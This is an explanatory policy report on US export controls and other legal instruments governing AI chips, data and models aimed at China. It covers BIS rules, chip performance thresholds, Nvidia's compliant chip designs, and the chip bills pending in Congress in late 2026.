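# US national security policy on data, chips and AI: instruments, timing and the costs of moving fast

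## Aims, agencies and basic terms

The US government controls who may buy, use and copy the components of advanced artificial intelligence, mainly to keep them away from China's military. The current policy dates from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring licenses to sell China the most capable AI chips and the machines that make them. The Biden administration widened those controls a year later. The government has since added rules on personal data, on American investment in Chinese technology firms, and on computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

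In BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access* (2024), officials argued that advanced chips go into next-generation weapons and that AI running on such chips can speed up military decisions, planning and logistics and improve radar, signals intelligence and jamming. They also cited the surveillance of citizens.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive branch agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI until Congress or the president supplies another, so a BIS rule on "SI chips" would cover AI chips.

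### Data, chips and models

To make an AI model, a developer runs a very large dataset through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. This produces a file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. A government that wants to keep the best models, known as frontier models, from a rival can therefore try to withhold the data, the chips or the finished model.

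Data and models are hard to guard because both are information. A thief can copy a file at almost no cost while leaving the original in place, and nobody can recall the copy. Some developers give their models' weights away, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Even when a developer keeps the weights private, a competitor can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

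An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running models. Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell lines are the best known. Somebody has to manufacture, ship, install and power each chip, and it can only be in one place at a time. Very few companies can manufacture these chips. Nvidia and its smaller American competitor AMD design their own but rely mostly on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. TSMC's most advanced production lines depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. A government can intervene at any of these companies.

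Chips can also be counted one by one, and it is hard to imagine counting training data that way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released Commerce Department licensing records in November 2026. The records showed that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then.

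All this makes chips easier to control than the alternatives, but still not easy. Smugglers can move them, and owners can rent them out. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, which the trade calls remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this practice to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into the top ten importers of AI chips. Under remote access, only the chip's output crosses the border, so the government again has to control the movement of information.

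### Two aims that get in each other's way

Washington wants to deny rivals the best AI and to have American companies keep building AI as fast as they can. Official documents often state the two aims together. In the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and a paragraph later wrote of new national security considerations that require coordinated action across the government. When BIS (2026) announced its latest chip rule in November, it committed in one sentence to spreading American technology around the world and keeping others from exploiting its sensitive parts.

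Satellite export controls are an example of this conflict. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies may have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets. This served the first aim, but it also gave foreign manufacturers a reason to build satellites without American components. They marketed these satellites as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American arms-export rules, and the American industry suffered.

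This account comes from a former congressman who voted for the measure, writing in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He is arguing against new chip controls, and he gives no figures to separate the effect of the export rules from other pressures on satellite makers. Congress did later move closer to his view. A defense act of January 2013 let the president return satellites to the milder commercial rules, more than fourteen years after the original vote.

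The aims do not always conflict. While AI chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one that an American laboratory cannot have, so export limits serve both aims. Senator Jim Banks based the GAIN AI Act on that idea. It would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia, with White House backing, led the lobbying that persuaded lawmakers to drop it from the defense bill in 2025. If chips are plentiful, the argument reverses, because each refused sale costs an American firm revenue that it could have spent on research and gives a customer to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Much of the dispute over export controls is about whether chips are scarce or plentiful.

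### Who does what

BIS carries out most of this policy. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it its authority, and its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover commercial goods, software and technology with military uses. BIS decides which chips need a license, rules on the applications and investigates violations. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications and can object.

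The Treasury's usual role in this field is to regulate investment. It runs the outbound investment rules, which forbid some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and require investors to report others. Congress wrote that program into law in December 2025 and extended it to supercomputing and hypersonic systems (Mayer Brown, *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule*, 2026). The Treasury also chairs the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American firms.

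The National Security Council is the president's staff for coordinating security policy, and it normally leaves the drafting of regulations to the departments. In an unusual exception, BIS issued a rule on remote access to AI chips in November 2026 and described it in a press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets that wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. BIS had earlier told companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it had pressed Congress for a new statute on the subject, apparently because it thought it needed one. It is therefore debatable whether the 2018 act authorizes the new rule.

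The Justice Department handles criminal cases. One example is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and large Nvidia customer. According to a New York Times account cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case passed to Justice in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. Commerce took no public step of its own against Megaspeed until November 23, 2026, about a year later. Justice also runs a separate program, in force since April 2025, that limits transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia and a few other countries.

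The Pentagon, which the administration prefers to call the Department of War, takes part in license reviews and keeps a list of Chinese military companies. People easily confuse this list with Commerce's export blacklist. The Pentagon's list mainly affects who may do business with the Pentagon, and does not by itself stop American firms from selling to the companies on it. Commerce has approved chip sales to Tencent and Alibaba, and both are now on the Pentagon's list.

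The government tests AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, and since the renaming order its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include testing American models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with their developers, and assessing adversaries' models.

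CAISI is very small for that job. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and no permanent director, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In the same report, former officials describe a recent request that CAISI's staff report informally to the White House. In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

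Congress writes the statutes that all these agencies depend on. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees oversee export controls, but members usually try to pass chip bills by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In early December 2026, three chip bills were about to be added. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, the MATCH Act would do the same for chipmaking equipment and press allies to follow, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after they leave the country. On December 3, Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed, Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the talks. Both chambers still had to vote on the final text.

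The outgoing, Republican-controlled Congress votes on it. Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 elections, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026), and the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Their margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate are well below the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so from January Democrats can pass a chip law only with Trump's signature or many Republican votes. They can investigate without either, and Democratic leaders have already promised to look into Nvidia and into how Commerce handled its licenses.

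### Four legal terms

An export license is the government's permission to send a specified item to a specified recipient. Most American goods don't need one. Where the EAR require a license, sending the item without one is illegal. BIS states in advance how it will treat applications, from case-by-case review to near-certain refusal. For AI chips, the license requirement depends on the destination and on computing power, which the EAR measure as total processing performance (TPP). The restricted countries, as this report calls them, face the strictest treatment. They are Macau and the states under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies headquartered in those places face many of the same limits wherever they take delivery. Nvidia, for example, needs a BIS license to ship an H200 to Tencent.

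A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's home country. If a chip company in California shows controlled design files to an Iranian engineer on its staff who has no green card, it has exported them to Iran under this rule. The rule exists because people can carry know-how abroad without customs officers detecting it.

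The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign organizations to which nobody may send controlled items without a license. A committee of several departments decides who goes on it. Since November 23, 2026, for instance, suppliers have needed a license to sell servers subject to the EAR to Singapore's Megaspeed, even though Singapore is a friendly country.

The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule reaches most of the world's supply of advanced chips. Under one version of the rule, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, even though Huawei had designed the chips and TSMC had made them in Taiwan.

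### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS issues its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 17, 2023: BIS widens the controls.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
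- December 2025: The Trump administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.
- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security.
- September 29, 2026: Trump orders the executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence".
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- November 19, 2026: The BIS rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect.
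- December 3, 2026: Senator Scott approves adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill.

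## Legal instruments and how quickly each takes effect

BIS can stop a chip shipment to China within hours by writing to the seller. Congress needs at least weeks, and usually more than a year, to do the same by statute. In general, the fewer people who must agree to a measure, the sooner it takes effect and the easier it is to withdraw.

### Letters and listings

The fastest instrument is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that a named transfer now needs a license. The EAR allow this when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that a product will end up in a use such as a Chinese military program. One senior BIS official can authorize the notice without any other department's agreement, and can give it orally if a written version follows within two working days. On August 26, 2022, the government informed Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips needed a license for China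 and Russia, effective immediately. The general rule on such chips came six weeks later.

BIS can withdraw a letter as quickly as it can issue one. On May 29, 2025, Synopsys, an American maker of chip design software, received a letter restricting its sales to China. BIS rescinded it on July 2, during trade negotiations with Beijing. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and outsiders may never hear of it unless that company discloses it. In June 2026, the government issued a letter limiting who could use the models of Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

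A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organizations to add to the Entity List. They need specific facts that give them reasonable cause to believe an organization is acting, or may well act, against American security or foreign policy interests. A majority can add a name, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. The committee has 30 days to vote on a proposal, and a department that loses can appeal as far as the president. A listing then takes effect almost immediately. Commerce announced Huawei's on May 15, 2019, and it took effect the next day.

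Deciding to act is the slow part. The procedure would have allowed Commerce to list Megaspeed earlier, but by the time the department did, the company was at the center of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* attributes Commerce's "nearly immediate" rules of November 2026 to that scandal and to the smuggling allegations.

### Executive orders

An executive order takes effect when the president signs it, unless it sets a later date. The White House budget office and the Justice Department normally check the draft, but the president alone decides. The next president can undo it just as quickly. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025.

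A president can issue an executive order quickly, but it mostly directs federal agencies. It can bind a private company only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power, and even then an agency often has to write the rules. Biden ordered limits on transfers of Americans' sensitive data in February 2024, but the Justice Department's rules for companies didn't take effect until April 2025, more than 13 months later.

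### Interim final rules and the missing comment period

Most federal regulations follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them, and then usually waits at least 30 days before the final rule applies. This often takes more than a year. BIS can instead issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. Parts of the October 2022 chip controls applied on the day BIS released them.

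The Export Control Reform Act exempts the government's functions under the act from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024), so BIS can restrict a chip without proposing the rule first. A practical reason for the exemption is that if BIS proposed in January to restrict a chip in July, Chinese buyers would have six months to stock up.

Congress used to be warier of the practice. An older export law contained much the same exemption, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* also records that Congress wanted BIS's predecessors to publish controls as proposals first, "to the extent practicable". The 2018 act requires advance comment only for some controls, notably those on "emerging and foundational" technologies. For regulatory changes in general, the U.S. Code requires the president to notify the Senate Banking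 Committee beforehand, but the committee cannot veto them.

The APA itself has an exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that it covers all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, data and technology across the border. Lawyers who spoke to Export Compliance Daily (2025) expected judges to decide for themselves whether it does. A former official said the declaration would change little for export rules, since Commerce already had its own exemption. It could matter more for rules under other statutes, such as the Treasury's limits on investment.

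The exemption from judicial review leaves companies with few ways to challenge a BIS decision. They cannot bring the usual APA claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. They can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, and BIS must offer a formal hearing before it imposes most civil penalties.

Two court cases show how much this exemption matters. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi sued over its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which the exemption does not cover, and a judge blocked the designation within two months of the listing. The textile company Changji Esquel sued over its place on the Entity List, arguing that the 2018 act did not cover human rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because Esquel had not shown the obvious overreach that such a claim requires.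 Anyone who challenges the November 2026 rule on remote access would probably face the same test, so the lawyers' doubts about BIS's authority may be reasonable but not enough to win.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. It required licenses for AI chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could get chips with few limits. Countries that were already restricted remained barred. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, were in a middle tier with national caps.

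FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that BIS would presume approval of license applications for these middle-tier countries until the country had used up its allocation. The standard allocation for 2025 through 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which is fewer than a large data center company can put on a single site.

The caps had several exceptions. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) lists universities and research organizations as examples of buyers who would benefit. Another exception covered companies headquartered in allied countries. Large cloud providers could get standing approval to build data centers abroad if they met security standards and kept most of their AI computing power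 in the United States and allied countries. The rule also required licenses to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 operations.

Industry objected to the rule's contents and to the haste. Jason Oxman, head of the trade group Information Technology Industry Council, accused the administration of "rushing a consequential and complex rule to completion" and asked Trump to withdraw it. Nvidia complained that the rule would restrict technology already found in gaming computers. These companies stood to lose sales, so their forecasts of harm deserve some suspicion. Their complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss, because the administration was imposing caps on friendly governments for years to come and asked for public comments only after it had issued the rule.

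The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule was easy to cancel because of its timetable. Comments were open for 120 days, and companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, almost four months after the administration left office. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The replacement took another 18 months. The November 2026 rule on remote access formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, effective November 19. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights, both of the license exceptions described above and the special authorization for data centers. Until that day, exporters who ignored the worldwide requirement were relying on a government announcement, while the regulations still required a license.

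### The affiliates rule

BIS moved even faster with its affiliates rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, the day it came out. Before then, a foreign subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could usually keep buying American goods unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too. The new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Holdings add up, so if one listed company owns 30 percent of a business and another owns 20 percent, the business is subject to the same license requirements as its owners. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

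Exporters had previously checked customers' names against a government list, but the rule also made them responsible for finding out who owned those customers. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much must investigate further or apply for a license.

The affiliates rule was in effect for six weeks. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. The United States would suspend the rule for a year, and China would suspend its export restrictions on rare earths, the metals that many motors, magnets and weapons need. The rule's suspension began on November 10. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not confirm that this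 covered the rule until early November. On November 9, a day before the rule was due to return, BIS published an extension of the suspension through January 10, 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) gives the full sequence.

BIS suspended the rule under the same exemption from public comment that it had used to issue it, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS has put off considering the comments companies submitted on the rule itself. The restrictions return in January 2027 unless BIS acts again. BIS can also bring them back sooner without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Companies therefore have to stay ready to comply with the rule, even though it may never return.

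The rule gave Washington something to trade for rare earths, which can be read as a success for quick rulemaking. But BIS had justified the rule as closing a loophole in national security controls, and that loophole has been open again for more than a year. Beijing has also learned that the US will negotiate over its security rules.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, but no agency or committee of Congress has to agree. On February 1, 2025, Trump used the act to order tariffs on Chinese goods that took effect three days later. That April, he raised a separate tariff on Chinese goods to 84 percent, and to 125 percent the next day.

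On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports, and the Court held that this does not include the power to tax them. Lower courts had reached similar conclusions in 2025 but let the tariffs continue during the appeals, so importers paid them for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled.

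The ruling probably leaves most other uses of IEEPA intact. The Court contrasted tariffs with presidents' long-standing uses of the act, such as blocking diamond imports from insurgents in Sierra Leone and banning transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. An order forbidding AI chip exports or investment in a Chinese AI company looks much more like these examples than like a tariff. The justices declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

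The Court noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so reading a taxing power into IEEPA would make part of the act unconstitutional. After this ruling, the Trump administration could hardly rely on IEEPA to collect the 25 percent of revenue it wanted when it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

New uses of the act are harder to predict. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political significance. They rejected an exemption for emergency laws. The other three considered the doctrine unnecessary in this case, so that part of the reasoning is not binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. Even the three who relied on it left open how it applies to foreign affairs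 powers other than tariffs. A president who used IEEPA to decide who may use an American AI model would test both points.

The act also bars the president from restricting the exchange of "information or informational materials", an exception that matters for data and software. In September 2020 a federal judge relied partly on it to block Trump's first attempt to remove TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from American app stores. Chips are not informational material, but it is unclear whether model weights are.

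The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first, and allocate scarce goods in the name of national defense. On April 3, 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump told the Federal Emergency Management Agency to keep masks and similar equipment in the country. The agency's rule restricting exports applied from April 7. A president could conceivably use the same power to put American buyers of AI chips first, which the GAIN AI Act would have done by statute.

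In October 2023, Biden used a different part of the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests, starting within 90 days. That requirement ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

### Statutes

A statute needs the agreement of both chambers and the president, unless Congress overrides his veto. Afterward only Congress can repeal it, although courts can strike it down. Congress can move quickly. The bill to force the sale of TikTok was introduced in the House on March 5, 2024, and a revised version became law 50 days later as part of a foreign aid package. TikTok's owner then had about nine months to find a buyer.

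Even when Congress makes it illegal for a president to trade away a restriction, it cannot easily make him enforce it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, but Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept renewing the order while he looked for a deal.

| Instrument | Who must agree | Fast case | Slower case | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | One BIS official | Nvidia, 2022: same day | None found | BIS |
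| Entity List addition | Majority of a committee of departments | Huawei, 2019: one day after announcement | Megaspeed: about a year after the case reached Justice | The committee, unanimously |
| Executive order | President | Revocation of Biden's AI order, 2025: same day | Data order, 2024: 13 months until the rules applied | President, Congress, courts |
| Interim final rule | BIS, after review by other departments | Affiliates rule, 2025: same day | Diffusion Rule repeal: 18 months after the announcement | BIS, Congress; courts in rare cases |
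| IEEPA | President | Tariffs on China, 2025: three days | Outbound investment rules: 17 months after the 2023 order | President, Congress, courts |
| Defense Production Act | President and the agency he picks | Mask exports, 2020: four days | AI developers' reports, 2023: 90 days | President, Congress, courts |
| Statute | Both chambers and the president | TikTok law, 2024: 50 days from first bill | Chip Security Act: 19 months so far | Congress, courts |

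### The three chip bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the oldest of the three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. The MATCH Act followed in the spring.

Supporters of the chip bills had begun trying to add them to the NDAA by July 17, when Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced the effort. The NDAA itself met resistance in Congress over the summer. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4 by 44 votes to 12, after a 14-hour session (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version, partly over the war with Iran. The House passed its own bill on July 22, by only 219 to 206.

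Only the Senate's version contained all three chip bills. It was apparently still a committee draft in mid-October, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill. The chip provisions were therefore part of the negotiations, but the GAIN AI Act had been dropped at the same stage a year earlier.

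Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had reached China but maintained that the company had obeyed the law, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable. The White House, which had not endorsed the bills, asked for additions to the AI OVERWATCH Act on overseas data centers.

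Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, notes that Scott first signaled support for the bills on December 3. He did so shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang. According to Eastland, negotiators had made few changes to the bills by then and expected to release the finished package within days. They had not released it by December 4.

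A veto seems unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending too much to reject the bill. However, Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent, but he was speaking before Scott's decision became public.

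Congress has little time, though. Trump signed the previous year's NDAA on December 18. If the two chambers have not passed this one before the new Congress meets on January 3, all three chip bills lapse. If they pass it only in the last days of December, Trump can block it by leaving it unsigned until Congress has adjourned, and Congress could not vote to override him. Even if he signs it in December, Commerce would still have to write the chip-tracking requirement, and the MATCH Act's controls would not apply to allies' companies until after a period of negotiation with those allies.

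## Limits on selling AI chips to China

The US government has used private letters, interim final rules and a deal made by the president to decide which AI chips Nvidia and AMD may sell in China, and Congress now wants to set the limits by law. Any such limit needs numerical thresholds, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below them.

### Measuring a chip

The EAR's main measure, TPP, is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It can perform twice as many 8-bit operations, but 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same result, so Nvidia cannot lower the score by quoting the speed for a different bit length. TPP excludes the doubled speeds that chipmakers often advertise, which assume that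 half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip.

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with advanced processes. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. Density matters because a manufacturer could otherwise evade a TPP limit by selling smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an H100 into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of only about 4,000, but its density would still be about 19.

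BIS set the current thresholds in October 2023. According to Mondaq, the strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Below that, a "gray zone" covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers of gray-zone chips had to notify BIS in advance, and BIS could still demand a license.

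Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to avoid all of these categories. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the gray zone's 2,400 threshold. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but leaves most of the computing capacity unused, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

### Three rules and the chips that got around them

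The October 2022 rule had a different weakness. It required a license only if a chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a version of the H100 with slower links, the H800.

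Slow links between chips hinder training, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but good engineers can program around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed and adopted the thresholds above, which covered the A800 and H800. It exempted chips not meant for data centers if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming chip, the RTX 4090, was a little over that limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

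The H20 was the more important workaround. It has only about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, but it can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, against 3,350 for the H100, and the 2023 thresholds did not count memory. A chip running a trained model has to keep rereading the model's weights as it generates an answer, so memory speed often matters more than computing power. The H20 could therefore compete with the H100 at running models.

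In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. Its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), argued that this memory gives advanced models the capacity and speed they need. The rule required a license for stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, a threshold that every stack then in production exceeded. It also used the foreign direct product rule to cover stacks made abroad, mostly by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea. Companies had to comply by December 31.

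However, the memory limit applied only to stacks sold separately, which Chinese designers such as Huawei needed for their own processors. Memory already packaged with a processor was exempt, so Nvidia could go on selling the H20. BIS had hindered Nvidia's Chinese competitors while leaving Nvidia's workaround in place. BIS conceded in the same document that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

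### The reversals of 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip with comparable memory or link speeds. In July the administration changed its mind and told Nvidia it would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

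On December 8 Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and AMD the MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and much faster memory than either.

In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) describes these reversals as a break with the long-standing American position that national security export controls are not negotiable.

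### Can the government charge for a license?

The legal objection to the 15 percent arrangement is that it amounts to an export tax, which the Constitution bans. The Supreme Court has applied that ban strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbor tax on exported cargo because the tax was based on the cargo's value rather than the services the exporter used. The Export Control Reform Act separately forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application. The administration's best reply was that the companies had agreed to pay.

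The administration found a more defensible method for the H200. BIS offered the easier license terms only for exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States on their way to China. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for those staying in the United States. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which concerns imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court's ruling against tariffs under IEEPA therefore does not directly affect the chip tariff. The Court upheld fees on imported oil under Section 232 in 1976.

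Khawam notes that critics have questioned the new tariff's legality too. They can argue that a duty falling mainly on goods about to leave the country is effectively an export tax. The government would reply that it collects the money at import and that the Constitution allows import duties. The government's position looks stronger than it did for the H20, but it is not certain to win. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest grounds to sue, but they depend on the government for their licenses.

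### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into effect on January 15, 2026, five weeks after Trump's announcement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from a "presumption of denial", under which BIS expects to refuse a license, to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit the chips Trump had already approved.

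| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | License needed from August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Escaped the 2022 rule; license needed from 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | License needed from August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | Escaped the 2022 rule; license needed from 2023 |
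| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Escaped the 2023 rule; license needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | about 900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. It must certify, too, that total shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.

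The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorized users from renting the chips, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications, though it may test a sample.

The rule treats Chinese companies more generously at home than abroad. If Tencent applies to buy H200s, BIS will consider the application on its merits if the data center is in Shenzhen, but still expects to refuse if it is in Singapore. This probably reflects the administration's wish to route the chips through the United States and collect its 25 percent more than any judgment about where Tencent is more dangerous.

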